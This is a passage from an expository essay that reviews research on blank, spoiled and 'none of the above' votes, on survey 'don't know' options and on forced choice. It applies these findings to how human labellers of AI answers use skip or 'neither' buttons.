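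These voters are hard to follow into the October runoff, which Rodrigo Paz of the Christian Democratic Party (PDC) won with 55% against the conservative former president Jorge Quiroga. Morales had said in September that he would not campaign for null votes again. Velasco Guachalla compared 339 municipalities, controlling for poverty, population and the first-round votes of several parties. She found that each extra percentage point of null votes in the first round was associated with about half a point more growth in the PDC's share, and concluded that the party had won over Morales loyalists who had cast null votes.

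That reading is reasonable, since those voters had little reason to prefer Quiroga, but the estimate doesn't mean that half of them switched to the PDC. The comparison leaves out the first-round vote for Andrónico Rodríguez, a left-wing candidate who had once seemed Morales's likely political heir. If Rodríguez did well in the same municipalities and his voters moved to the PDC, the party's vote would have grown there even if every null voter had cast a null vote again. At least some did, since the EU Election Observation Mission found supporters posting null votes again on the day of the runoff.

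### Inside the envelopes in Wallonia

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by looking at the ballots themselves, although governments rarely allow it. Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south of Belgium, let Pilet and colleagues examine ballots from its 2018 local elections. They had two months before officials had to destroy the ballots.

The researchers chose 49 of the region's 262 municipalities to reflect its provinces and its mix of town and country. They drew counting stations at random within each municipality, and then bags of ballots within each station. Every bag had an envelope for invalid votes, and these envelopes yielded 13,243 ballots. On average, 34.5% were blank and 65.4% were null. An earlier study of 2,000 Walloon ballots by Geoffrey Pion also found that about one third were blank and two thirds null.

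The team then took a random sample of 6,453 null ballots and recorded why each was invalid. To cast a valid vote, voters had to use the red pen in the polling booth to fill in the circle beside a party list or beside candidates on a single list. The researchers classed a null ballot as a mistake if the voter seemed to be trying to support somebody, and as deliberate if not. The last column of the table shows their averages converted into shares of all invalid votes.

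| What was on the ballot | Classed as | Share of null ballots | Share of all invalid votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on two lists | Mistake | 34.0% | 22.2% |
| Wrong pen or wrong kind of mark | Mistake | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| Large cross over the whole paper | Deliberate | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| Written message | Deliberate | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Drawing | Deliberate | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| Votes on more than two lists | Deliberate | 6.9% | 4.5% |
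| Insult | Deliberate | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Nothing | Blank | – | 34.5% |

Overall, 56.7% of the null ballots were deliberate, 43.1% were mistakes, and a few were left unclassified. It would therefore be wrong to treat all null votes as protest.

Pilet and colleagues report that 73.9% of all invalid votes were protests and 26.1% were errors. They counted every blank ballot as a protest, on the grounds that people who leave a ballot blank, like those who deliberately spoil one, are expressing discontent with the parties, the politicians or the system. A blank ballot can't confirm this, because the voter may also have had no opinion, or have come only because voting is compulsory in Belgium. In their own review of earlier research, they mention lack of interest as a possible reason for blank votes, and in Ecuador blank votes were linked to less schooling and not to opposition.

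Leaving the blanks unattributed changes the picture:

- deliberate null votes: 0.654 × 0.567 = 37%
- mistaken null votes: 0.654 × 0.431 = 28%
- blank votes, reason unknown: 34.5%

The deliberate share of invalid votes could then range from 37%, if no blank was deliberate, to about 72%, if all of them were. The upper figure is slightly below the published 73.9%, a difference the article does not explain. It may come from how the researchers averaged across municipalities.

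Even the 37% covers all deliberate acts, some of which may not have been protests. Someone who didn't care about the election and resented having to attend could put a large cross through the paper. Some voters drew hearts, flowers or smiley faces, while others drew political symbols. The written messages are more informative, and include a complaint that all politicians are liars and demands for more equality for women or an end to immigration. But only about 10% of all invalid ballots had a message or insult on them, so most gave no written explanation.

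The line between mistakes and deliberate acts also depends on how the researchers classified people who voted for more than one list. They treated two lists as a mistake and three or more as deliberate. They chose this rule after seeing that most such ballots had votes on either two lists or nearly all of them, with very few in between. Voting across lists was legal in Belgian local elections until 1976, so some people may have been following the old rule, as Karl did with "neither". Still, the category makes up more than a fifth of all invalid votes, and some of these voters may have known that their ballots would not count.

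Election officials also affected the results. Some accepted ballots on which the voter had circled a name instead of filling in the circle beside it, while others rejected them. The share of null votes that were deliberate ranged from 26% in one municipality to 94% in another, and differences in how strictly officials judged ballots may explain part of this range.

Once the ballots were sorted, the researchers checked which local conditions went with each kind. Mistakes were more common where the ballot listed more candidates, as the theory of confusion predicts. In Liège, for example, voters faced 12 lists with 392 names. Deliberate invalid votes, in which the researchers included blanks, were not significantly more or less common where there were more lists. They were more common where radical parties were standing. The researchers had expected those parties to reduce the number of invalid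 ballots by attracting protest voters.

Both mistakes and deliberate invalid votes were more common in municipalities with greater income inequality. A researcher with only the combined total would have found the link with inequality and could have cited it as evidence either that invalid votes were mistakes or that they were deliberate. These comparisons cover only 49 municipalities and one factor at a time, so they don't show whether inequality itself was the cause. Large towns, for instance, may have both more inequality and longer ballots.

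Brussels allows a rough comparison with a different ballot form. All its municipalities vote by computer. The software prompts people to vote again if they make a mistake, and the screen shows a blank vote as an option. In 2018, 6.0% of votes in Brussels were invalid, so nearly all of those must have been deliberate blank votes. In Wallonia, blank and deliberately spoiled papers made up about 4.8% of votes. The two electorates differ in many ways, so the form may not explain the gap. But some Belgian researchers have argued that a blank button makes refusing to choose look as legitimate as voting for a party. The button also makes blank votes less ambiguous, because a person has to select it, whereas an empty paper ballot may come from someone who never tried to vote.

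## What voters say, and what they do when offered "none of the above"

Researchers can also ask people why they left a ballot blank. Surveys link each person's vote to their knowledge and opinions, so researchers don't have to guess about individuals from district totals. But surveys rely on people remembering what they did and being willing to admit it. Experiments avoid part of this problem by changing the ballot and recording what people choose.

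### Asking Bolivians about a judges' election

In 2011 Bolivians elected their senior judges, and 60% of the votes were blank or spoiled. *Ignorance or Opposition?* (Driscoll and Nelson, 2014) uses a nationally representative survey in which people reported how they had voted.

They used a *multinomial logit*, a model for choices with more than two outcomes. It compares each outcome with a reference, such as a valid vote, and estimates separately how a characteristic affects each one. With political knowledge as the only characteristic, the model would be:

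ln(P(null) / P(valid)) = a₁ + b₁ × knowledge

ln(P(blank) / P(valid)) = a₂ + b₂ × knowledge

Suppose b₁ is 0.7 and b₂ is zero. Each extra point on the knowledge scale then about doubles the odds of a null vote relative to a valid one (exp(0.7) is about 2) but doesn't change the odds of a blank vote relative to a valid one. A model that combined null and blank votes into a single category would estimate one weaker effect for both.

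Driscoll and Nelson found that political concerns drove both blank and null votes, but null votes were more common among politically sophisticated people. Their one-page summary, *What Can We Learn from Blank and Invalid Voting?*, describes null votes as instrumental, meaning voters cast them to achieve something. That fits the signalling account of protest better than the expressive one, although sophisticated voters may also enjoy refusing for its own sake.

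The finding about blank votes differs from the pattern in the Ecuadorian returns, where opposition to the ruling party was associated with null votes for mayor but not with blank ones. Both results could be right. Few voters know much about candidates for a court, so a Bolivian could dislike the government and also have no idea whom to choose. A link between blank votes and political opinions shows that opinions mattered, but it doesn't rule out ignorance of the candidates.

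### How many people know they cast an invalid vote

In *None of the Above*, a book about protest voting in Latin America, Cohen (2024) argues that error is not the main cause of invalid votes in presidential elections. These elections are simple, since voters choose one person from a list of well-known candidates. The rate of invalid votes in first rounds has also stayed roughly flat since the region's transitions to democracy in the 1970s and 1980s, averaging 5.9%. If mistakes were the main cause, the rate should have fallen as people gained experience of voting.

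Cohen also read 1,995 news stories that mentioned blank or spoiled votes in presidential elections. Only 3% attributed them to error, while 12% mentioned hostility to the candidates and 15% described campaigns for invalid votes. This is weak evidence about motive because journalists can't watch people vote either, and campaigns are more newsworthy than mismarked ballots.

Cohen's comparison of surveys with official results is more useful. The AmericasBarometer, a regional survey project, lets people report that they cast a blank or spoiled vote. Cohen compared these reports with the official rate of invalid votes for 21 surveys conducted within a year of an election. In a third of them, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the rest, the median survey rate was 1.7 percentage points below the official rate. Many people who cast invalid votes therefore know that they did.

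The shortfall may also give a rough idea of how common mistakes are. People who spoil a ballot without noticing will tell an interviewer that they voted for a candidate, so a survey cannot count them. In an election with the average invalid rate of 5.9%, a shortfall of 1.7 points would be 29% of all invalid votes. That is close to the 28% of invalid ballots in Wallonia that looked like mistakes, but the match may be a coincidence, because some people who deliberately cast a blank vote hide it out of embarrassment and others forget.

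Cohen's conclusion may not extend to more complicated ballots. Alvarez and colleagues describe Hill and Young's study of invalid ballots from Australia's 2004 federal election, where voters had to number the candidates in order of preference. About 60% of the invalid ballots had marks suggesting that the voter had tried to cast a valid vote, 15% had writing on them, and most of the rest were blank.

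Surveys are less reliable on reasons than on actions. A Bolivian who recognised none of the judges' names might have left the ballot blank out of ignorance, learned the next day that most votes were blank or spoiled, and later told an interviewer that the blank vote was a protest. Opinions can also shift after an election, so a low opinion of the government in a later survey doesn't prove that the person held it on election day. Political knowledge is harder to invent afterwards, so its link to null votes is one of the safer findings from Bolivia.

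A protest vote may depend on how many other people the voter expects to join in. Researchers studying real elections often also have no information about those expectations, as Feltham, Schram and Sloof (2025) point out in *The Role of Opinion Polls in Coordination Amongst Protest Voters*.

Cohen found little sign that people who cast invalid votes were unusually apathetic where voting is compulsory, even though the invalid rate there averaged 8.2%, against 4.1% elsewhere. She describes them as habitual voters who dislike the candidates but would feel wrong staying at home. They differ from typical activists. Of the people who reported casting an invalid vote or joining a street protest in the past year, only 2% had done both, and those who cast invalid votes were less interested in politics than street protesters or people who voted for outsider candidates.

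### Campaigns that give the vote a meaning

When a campaign asks voters to spoil their ballots, observers can know much more about why they did so, as in Ecuador's 2021 presidential election. Yaku Pérez, an indigenous candidate, narrowly missed the runoff, alleged fraud, and said he would spoil his ballot. His party and the country's largest indigenous organisation asked their supporters to do the same. The share of invalid votes rose from 12.7% in the first round to 17.9% in the runoff, compared with 7.0% in the 2017 runoff.

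Voters posted pictures of their ballots online. One had rejected the options by writing an obscene insult about the candidates, and another had protested against the process by writing that nobody would be able to steal this vote. Officials counted both ballots as null. Bolivian officials did the same with such ballots in 2025, when one campaign attracted people with either grievance.

Cohen found campaigns for invalid votes in 26% of Latin American presidential elections since the transitions to democracy. Invalid votes rose after half of these campaigns, but she concludes that campaigns tend to appear where people are already inclined to protest. The campaigns therefore can't have caused all of the increase.

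Cohen ran survey experiments in Peru that varied a campaign's features to see which made it persuasive. Many respondents strongly disapproved of such campaigns in general, but approval rose when the grievance was serious, such as corruption or probable electoral fraud. It rose most among people who strongly supported democracy. Respondents also preferred campaigns led by citizens' groups to those led by politicians, who can look like sore losers if they have just lost an election.

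Cohen controlled what respondents read about the campaign, so unmeasured differences between real campaigns can't explain the differences in approval. But people who approve of a campaign may not join it, and someone who supports the cause may still vote for the least bad candidate.

### Unhappy, uninformed or uninterested

A printed "none of the above" (NOTA) option makes it easier to identify when voters are refusing to choose. Nevada has offered one since 1976. According to IVN's *Would You Vote for 'None of the Above'?*, the state's chief election officer defended it as a way for voters to express dissatisfaction. Damore, Waters and Bowler (2011), in *Unhappy, Uninformed, or Uninterested?*, suggested that uninformed or uninterested voters might also choose it.

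The wording of the option doesn't show which kind is most common. Voters might choose "None of these candidates" because they dislike all of them, have never heard of them, or came to vote in a different contest and don't care about this one. Alvarez and colleagues also thought it hard to say whether NOTA votes are protests.

In *The effect of a "none of the above" ballot paper option*, Ambrus, Greiner and Zednik (2020) surveyed people online in the weeks before the 2016 US presidential election and Austria's presidential runoff that year. Some participants saw the real ballot, and others saw the same ballot with NOTA added. More people took part when NOTA was available, and candidates from outside the political establishment received a smaller share of the votes. People unhappy with the candidates or with the establishment in general chose NOTA more often.

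A press release from BlueSky Education adds that NOTA drew votes from Donald Trump in the American experiment. The effects came mainly from people who disliked the set of candidates or had not voted for a major party at the previous election. In Austria, where both candidates were far from the political centre, participants chose NOTA more often and it took votes from both.

These results show that without a "none of the above" option, a few of Trump's votes came from people who would rather have chosen nobody. A labelling screen with no "neither" button could likewise mix rejections of both answers with real preferences.

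The evidence about motive is less direct. The researchers chose which ballot participants saw, but not how participants felt about the candidates, so unhappy participants may also have differed from the others in knowledge or interest. Their unhappiness also covers two motives, since people who dislike the candidates reject them, while people who dislike the whole establishment may be protesting against the process.

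*The effect of a 'None of the above' ballot paper option* (Ambrus, Greiner and Zednik, 2025) also reports a related laboratory experiment in which an establishment candidate could propose a fair policy or a selfish one, and voters could support that candidate or an inefficient protest option. NOTA again took votes from the protest option, but the candidates anticipated this and made more unfair proposals. Voters could now object without any risk to the candidate, so the candidate had less reason to please them.

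Researchers can also study motive by asking people whether they would use NOTA if they had it. In *Ignorance, Alienation, Protest or Distrust?*, Plescia, Kritzinger and Singh analysed surveys from eight European countries after the 2019 European Parliament elections. Alienation and indifference explained the choice of NOTA better than ignorance did. The option therefore also attracted indifferent people who had no particular complaint.

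A later article from the project, *Who would vote NOTA?*, reports that adding the option would reduce invalid votes more than it would reduce abstention, and much more than it would reduce votes for protest parties. Choosing it was related to political knowledge and distrust of political institutions. These answers are about a hypothetical ballot, and people may overestimate how willing they would be to vote just to reject everyone.

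### Where India's NOTA votes came from

After India adopted electronic voting machines, voters could no longer spoil a ballot. Anyone who wanted to turn out and choose nobody had to tell a clerk, who recorded it in a ledger beside the voter's thumbprint. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered election officials to add a "none of the above" (NOTA) button. Even if NOTA gets a majority, the leading candidate takes the seat.

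In *None Of The Above*, Ujhelyi, Chatterjee and Szabó (2020) studied how voters used the "none of the above" option in state elections. On average, 1.5% of voters in a constituency chose it, with a range of 0.1% to 11%. In total, 2.5 million people chose it, even though it could not win.

The researchers wanted to know what NOTA voters would have done without the option. Indian states vote in different years, so some held their latest election just before the court's decision and others just after. Turnout should have risen more in the states with the button if NOTA voters would otherwise have stayed at home, but the button should not have changed turnout if they would have voted for candidates.

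Turnout rose by about 3 percentage points more in the states with NOTA. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.4 points. Only about 1% of eligible voters chose NOTA, so if the true effect was 3 points, most of the extra voters must have come for some reason other than to choose it. When the researchers followed the same constituencies in five states, the increase was 1.2 points and could have been due to chance.

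They therefore built a model of individual choice. Each simulated voter assigns a value to every candidate, to NOTA and to staying at home, then chooses the option with the highest. These values depend on features such as the candidate's party, age and caste, and some also vary with the voter's caste, literacy and occupation. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced the real results, then removed NOTA from 520 constituencies and recorded what the simulated voters did instead.

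Without NOTA, 68% of NOTA voters in the average constituency would have abstained. The rest would have spread their votes over many candidates, so NOTA changed the winner in only 2 of the 520 constituencies. This result depends on using a model that accounts for differences between voters. In a simpler logit model, people who lose an option switch to the remaining ones in proportion to how popular those already are. About as many Indians abstained as voted for each of the two largest parties, so the simpler model would predict nearly equal numbers of NOTA voters abstaining and voting for each of those parties. In the full model, more than five times as many would have abstained as would have voted for the larger party.

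Indian voters had no way to cast an invalid vote in secret, so NOTA had few invalid votes to replace. This would explain the apparent conflict with the European survey, in which NOTA would mainly replace such votes. Where people can already leave a ballot blank, adding NOTA may mostly make it easier to identify those who would have done so anyway.

### Did India's NOTA voters mean to protest?

Ujhelyi and colleagues define a protest voter as anyone who chooses NOTA, so their figures show how NOTA voters would behave without that option, but not that protest was their motive. The researchers do test some other explanations for choosing NOTA.

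NOTA did not take an unusual number of votes from the candidates listed next to it on the machine, which would be expected if people had pressed it by accident. In the 2014 national election, NOTA got 1.28% of the vote in states that had already used it and 1.09% in the others. If people had wrongly believed that NOTA could cancel an election, its share should have been lower in the states where voters had already seen that it couldn't.

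Indifference doesn't explain the results well either. Someone who enjoys taking part but doesn't care who wins would have voted before NOTA existed, picking a candidate at random. But in the model, most NOTA voters would have stayed home without NOTA, and the rest would not have split evenly among the candidates.

Ignorance is harder to rule out as an explanation. A person who knows nothing about the candidates and doesn't want to choose blindly might stay home when the machine lists only names but vote when it has a NOTA button, which would raise turnout just as protest would. The researchers reply that one uninformed vote is very unlikely to decide a large election, and that a cautious voter can pick a candidate with no chance of winning. This weakens the argument from the swing voter's curse, in which people abstain to leave the decision to those who know more. But someone may dislike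 choosing blindly even when their vote won't affect the result.

Literacy data provide some evidence against ignorance as an explanation for NOTA votes, though that evidence depends on a model. Constituencies with more illiterate voters had more NOTA votes, but according to the model, literate people living there cast most of them. If the model is right, it would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from the constituency totals that the NOTA votes came mainly from illiterate voters. The model's estimate is also an inference, because nobody observed how any individual voted.

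The model's clearest pattern is in seats that India reserves for candidates from historically disadvantaged groups. Voters from outside those groups were 4.4 percentage points more likely to choose NOTA in seats reserved for Scheduled Tribes than in seats with no reservation. For minority voters, the difference was only 0.8 points. Ujhelyi and colleagues suggest that majority voters felt unrepresented in the reserved seats. Those voters might have disliked the particular candidates or objected to the rule that limited who could stand, but their NOTA votes would have been recorded the same way in either case.

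### A ballot with nothing to protest against

If voters choose a labelled option only to protest, nobody should choose it when there is nothing to protest about. Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro ran such an election in a Sydney laboratory for *The Case for Nil Votes*. Participants voted in groups of six for A or B, one of which had been randomly selected as correct. Everyone earned $15 if their group elected the correct one and $5 if it did not, so they all wanted the same result.

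Three people in each group received a hint that was right 90% of the time. The other three received a sheet marked "No Hint". Voting cost 20 cents. In some sessions people could abstain for free, and in others abstaining cost $5, which made voting practically compulsory. Some ballots also had a *nil* option, which counted for neither side.

The people without a hint could only do harm by guessing. If just the three informed people vote, and each follows the hint, the group is right whenever at least two of the hints are right:

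0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If the three uninformed people also vote, but choose at random, and a coin toss settles ties, the chance of a correct result falls to about 0.859. A correct result is worth $10 more to each member than a wrong one, so the guesses cost each member about $1.13 on average.

The table shows what the uninformed participants did. Each column covers 33 or 36 people.

| Choice without a hint | Voluntary, no nil option | Voluntary, nil option | Compulsory, no nil option | Compulsory, nil option |
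|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 33% | 86% | 58% |
| Abstain | 45% | 45% | 0% | 3% |
| Nil | – | 21% | – | 39% |
| Invalid | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

No informed participant chose nil. People can therefore use a labelled option to express a lack of information, and in this election they used it for almost nothing else. The fall in votes for A or B was clear under compulsory voting, but under voluntary voting it was small enough to be due to chance, according to the researchers' simplest test.

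When people had to vote and had no nil option, five of the 36 uninformed participants cast invalid ballots. Four left theirs blank and one wrote in a nil option. These were almost certainly deliberate, though there were no politicians or parties to protest against. This makes it hard to defend Pilet and colleagues' decision to count every blank ballot in Wallonia as a protest.

Many people guessed even though they had an easy way not to. Ambrus and colleagues estimated that about 45% of participants would vote for A or B whatever else the ballot offered, perhaps because anything less didn't feel like proper voting. These participants did not seem to think they knew the answer, since they expected other people without hints to split fairly evenly between A and B. A labeller like Ines, who has never heard of warfarin, may likewise pick an answer even when she could press "cannot judge". A low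 rate of "cannot judge" is therefore poor evidence that labellers know the subject.

Earlier experiments had shown people leaving a decision to others who knew more. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey found that participants voted to offset the partisans, and that uninformed people abstained when the two outcomes were equally likely and neither side had more partisans. The researchers decided who received information, so abstaining could not reflect a hidden difference in education or interest.

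People can also defer too much. Ambrus and colleagues describe an experiment by Morton and Tyran in which some participants had good information and others had slightly worse. Many of the less informed abstained even when the gap was so small that the group would have done best if everyone had voted. Likewise, a family doctor who leaves the warfarin pair to pharmacists may be withholding a judgement that would have improved the result.

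Making people vote can encourage them to learn more. When Großer and Seebauer let participants buy information, more bought it when voting was compulsory than when it was voluntary. But many voted without buying any. Removing the skip button might therefore lead some labellers to look up warfarin and others to guess.

### When people have to answer

In the laboratory, 21% of uninformed people chose nil when they could abstain for free, and 39% did when abstaining cost $5. Ujhelyi and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated compulsory voting in India. NOTA's share of the electorate rose from 1.6% to 8.5%, and more than a quarter of those who had abstained chose it.

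Those people could already have voted NOTA but had not thought it worth the trip. Many of them probably had less to protest about than the original 1.6%. A labeller is in much the same position, because each pair needs some response before the next one appears. Some labellers who would not have gone out of their way to reject the answers are therefore likely to click "neither".

Election returns could not have shown this, because they record how many people chose NOTA but not what the same people would have done on a different ballot. Random assignment lets researchers find that out for groups of voters. In the laboratory experiments, the researchers also knew which voters were uninformed, so they could show that people sometimes deliberately refuse to choose only because they lack knowledge. But none of these ballots had separate options for rejecting the candidates and objecting to the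 election, so the experiments could not distinguish Ruth's reason for pressing "neither" from Tomás's.

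## Experiments on "don't know" and skip options

Survey respondents resemble labellers more than voters do, because they answer one question after another from a list of answers somebody else wrote. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether that list should include "don't know". The option may keep out guesses, or it may lose the opinions of people who would rather not think. Both sides have run experiments that offer "don't know" to only a randomly chosen subset of respondents.

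### Opinions about an imaginary law

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. When the researchers offered a "no opinion" option, at most a tenth gave an opinion.

This result is the usual argument for offering a "no opinion" option, since the option removed at least two thirds of the worthless answers. But the law was imaginary, so nobody could have a real opinion about it, and every "no opinion" was an improvement. On a real issue, the option might also remove real opinions, and Bishop's experiment could not detect that loss.

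People who give opinions on matters they know nothing about don't seem to answer at random. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about obscure bills and found that the answers correlated with respondents' confidence in the government. Respondents apparently guessed what the bill was about and answered on that basis. Ines, who has never heard of warfarin, might similarly choose whichever answer sounds more like a doctor. Other labellers who don't know the drug might do the same, and their shared guess would look like agreement.

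### An invitation to stop thinking

Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued the opposite in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys, carried out face to face and by telephone around 1990.

Their reasoning starts from what a guess looks like over time. Suppose people with real opinions give the same answer 90% of the time when an interviewer asks again, and people who guess between two answers do so 50% of the time. If leaving out "no opinion" turns a fifth of respondents into guessers, overall consistency should fall to 82%:

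0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Krosnick and colleagues found no such loss of quality. Answers given without the option were about as consistent over time as those given with it, and about as responsive to a deliberate change in the question. People with the least schooling and those who put little effort into the interview were the most likely to choose the option. Less schooling could mean less knowledge, but people also chose the option more often late in a survey, which suggests satisficing. The researchers concluded that offering the option can discourage people from reporting opinions they have.

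McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, found no gain in reliability from these filters in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence when the expected difference is small. If leaving out "don't know" made only a tenth of respondents guess, consistency in the example would fall from 90% to 86%, which a comparison of two groups of 300 people could easily miss. Still, many survey organisations followed the advice and stopped offering the option.

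### The dispute moves online

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested that advice on an online panel. They asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a minimum wage and the estate tax, a tax on inherited wealth. A random half saw only "support" and "oppose", while the other half also saw "don't know". The researchers told everyone in advance that they could leave questions blank.

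In the half without a "don't know" option, people skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. In the other half, they skipped or chose "don't know" 2,868 times, or about 15% of the time. The rate was 38.5% for the estate tax and between 6% and 20% for the other policies. One respondent answered "don't know" on the estate tax and later got the same question without that option. The respondent wrote to the researchers to say that the second answer was forced and should not count.

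A labelling screen that allows skipping but doesn't list "cannot judge" beside the two answers may therefore record almost no skips, however unsure the labellers are. Like labellers, the people in this experiment were paid to answer on a screen, so the result probably applies to labelling better than the results of Krosnick's interviews do.

The two sides of the dispute predict different effects from removing "don't know". If the people who choose it mostly have an opinion but don't want to work it out, removing it should add answers without changing the split between support and opposition. If they have no opinion, it should add guesses, which move the split towards 50–50.

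Across all respondents and policies, the shift was about 1 percentage point in the direction that guessing would produce, small enough to be due to chance. The shift was larger among less informed people. Elkjær and Wlezien asked five factual questions about politics, and 18% of people got at most one right. In this group, offering "don't know" moved the balance of opinion away from an even split by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. The best-informed people barely changed on any of these. With eight policies tested, chance might have produced one such result, but probably not three. On three other policies, including vaccine mandates, the least informed did not move in the predicted direction.

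Coin-tossing doesn't fully explain the estate tax result, though. Among the least informed people who gave an opinion, 39% wanted to keep the tax when "don't know" was available, and about 49% did when it wasn't. To move the figure that far by answering at random, guessers would have had to make up about nine tenths of the group:

0.09 × 0.39 + 0.91 × 0.50 = 0.49

Either some of them leaned towards keeping the tax, as Schuman and Presser's results would suggest, or the true shift was smaller than 10 points, which is possible because the estimate is imprecise.

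People who were offered a "don't know" option but gave an opinion were also more confident in it than people who weren't offered the option. The difference was small on the minimum wage and large on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien read this as a sign that the option removes answers from people who have no real opinion. That may be right, but people with weak opinions are probably also the least willing to work out what they think, so those who choose "don't know" to save effort could be just as unsure as those with no opinion.

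Adam Berinsky found that some people also say "don't know" to hide socially unacceptable opinions on topics such as racial integration. A labeller comparing two answers about religion or race might press "cannot judge" for the same reason.

Together, the experiments support Krosnick for people who know the subject and Bishop for people who don't. Asking a pharmacist to choose between the two warfarin answers would probably recover a usable judgement, but asking Ines would add a guess to the data, possibly a biased one.

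### How forcing a choice changes the winner

The survey experiments compare people who could decline with people who could not, but they can't show whether any one person's answers are consistent with each other. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) by showing participants every combination of two to five headsets from a set of five, 26 in all. One group had to pick a headset each time, while the other could press "I'm not choosing now".

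At the end, each person made a final choice from one randomly selected combination, and one participant in four won the headset they had picked. Winners who had put off choosing from that combination paid a small fee (£1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second), while those who changed an earlier choice paid much more.

People who could put off choosing were generally more consistent when they did choose. An inconsistent person might pick headset A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Among people who had to choose, those who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire were more likely to be inconsistent. The option to put off choosing may have improved consistency by letting people skip the hardest comparisons, without making them think more clearly. Either way, developers benefit because the recorded choices contain fewer contradictions.

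This seems to conflict with Krosnick's finding that removing the option does no harm, but survey respondents could save effort by answering "no opinion" for free, while people choosing a headset had to pay a fee to put off the choice. The fee made putting it off a poor way to save effort, so that option probably attracted people who really were undecided. A free skip button that brings up the next pair is closer to the survey's "no opinion" option.

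Dhar (1997) found that people decline to choose more often when the options are close in attractiveness. The people who decline are therefore not a random sample, and forcing them to choose can change which option wins. Suppose 100 shoppers are offered three televisions, a cheap one with a poor picture, an expensive one with an excellent picture, and one in between. The cheap set appeals most to 30 of them, the expensive one to 30, and the middle one to 10, while the other 30 can't decide. If everyone must buy, and the undecided choose the middle set because it is easy to justify, it wins with 40%. If the undecided can decline to buy, the middle set gets 10 of the 70 purchases, or 14%, and comes last.

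In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that when people were allowed to choose nothing, options in the middle of the range and options that were average in every respect lost share relative to the rest. Forcing people to choose had therefore overstated how popular those options were.

Dhar and Simonson also found that the no-choice option strengthened the *attraction effect*, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes that option more popular. This finding is less likely to matter for labelling. Experiments on the effect usually describe products with a few numbers, such as a price and a picture-quality score. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylised options, and they did not find it in their own studies of that kind. Two written answers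 to a medical question are much closer to these less stylised options than to pairs of scores.

A middle option needs at least three options, so the television example applies to labellers who rank several answers at once. Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002) studied a problem that can also arise with two. Their six studies examined the effect of removing a neutral answer. Without it, people tended to favour the option that was better on the more important attribute. Owen, the pharmacist who finds one warfarin answer harder to misread and the other more useful, might choose the safer answer every time if he couldn't answer "neither". The data would then show a firm preference for the safer answer, but not that he found the other more useful.

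A "neither" button can affect the result even if nobody presses it. In *Rejectable Choice Sets* (2011), Parker and Schrift argue that a no-choice option leads people to consider whether each option meets their minimum needs, as well as which is best. Suppose labellers consider an early warning about ibuprofen essential. With only two buttons, some of them may choose answer B for its useful advice. Adding a "neither" button may prompt them to check whether each answer is acceptable, notice that B's warning comes too late, and choose A instead. Discarding the "neither" responses would therefore not recover the labels that a two-button screen would have produced.

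People who read the labels can also misinterpret them. Misbach (2026), a report for Vanderbilt's business school on *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences*, describes research showing that observers take too little account of how few options a person had. For example, someone who votes for one of two flawed candidates may only consider the other one worse. Similarly, a developer who sees that a labeller chose B could mistakenly conclude that the labeller thought B was good.

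### Refusing to put a price on a river

People with strong views on an issue that a survey ignores may also express those views through their answers to other questions. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* calls this *response substitution*. The researchers found that simply giving people a place to state their concern remedied this. Without one, a developer could mistake Tomás's protest for evidence that the model gives poor medical advice.

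Economists face the same problem when they try to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe a plan to clean up the river and ask people how much they would pay for it, or whether they would vote for it if it raised their taxes by a stated amount. Some people say they would pay nothing. They may not care about the river, or they may have misunderstood the plan. They may also care about the river but think the company that polluted it should pay, which economists call a *protest zero*.

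These zeros need different treatment. A person who doesn't care about the river values the plan at nothing, so the average should include that zero. A protest zero reflects what the person thinks of the payment, not how much they value the river. Researchers therefore ask everyone who answers zero to give a reason, usually from a list, and decide which reasons count as protest.

That decision can change the result a good deal. Suppose that 60 of 100 people would pay an average of $50 each and 40 say zero, for these reasons:

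| Reason for answering zero | People |
|---|---|
| The river isn't worth anything to me | 12 |
| I can't afford it | 8 |
| The polluter should pay | 10 |
| I already pay enough tax | 6 |
| I didn't understand the plan | 4 |

The 60 people who would pay offer $3,000 in total. Counting every zero gives an average of $30. Leaving out the people who didn't understand gives $3,000 / 96, or about $31. Also leaving out those who blame the polluter gives about $35. If the researcher treats "I already pay enough tax" as a protest too, the average becomes $37.50, so the exclusions alone have raised it by a quarter.

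The tax answer is hard to classify because it could mean either "this plan isn't worth more tax to me" or "you have no right to ask me for more". A follow-up question can distinguish these motives only if it lists them as separate reasons. People may also choose the reason that sounds more respectable, such as blaming a polluter rather than admitting they don't care about a river.

Leaving protesters out also assumes that they value the river about as much as everyone else does. If they value it more, even $37.50 is too low. Similarly, a developer who deletes protest skips assumes that labellers such as Tomás have about the same preferences as the other labellers.

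The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable enough to help set damages for oil spills. In 1993 the panel advised researchers to offer a "no answer" option next to "yes" and "no", and to ask everyone who chose it why. It suggested sorting the explanations into types, including rough indifference between yes and no, a need for more time or information, a preference for some other way of making the decision, and boredom with the survey. These are close to the reasons Owen, Ines, Tomás and Mei had.

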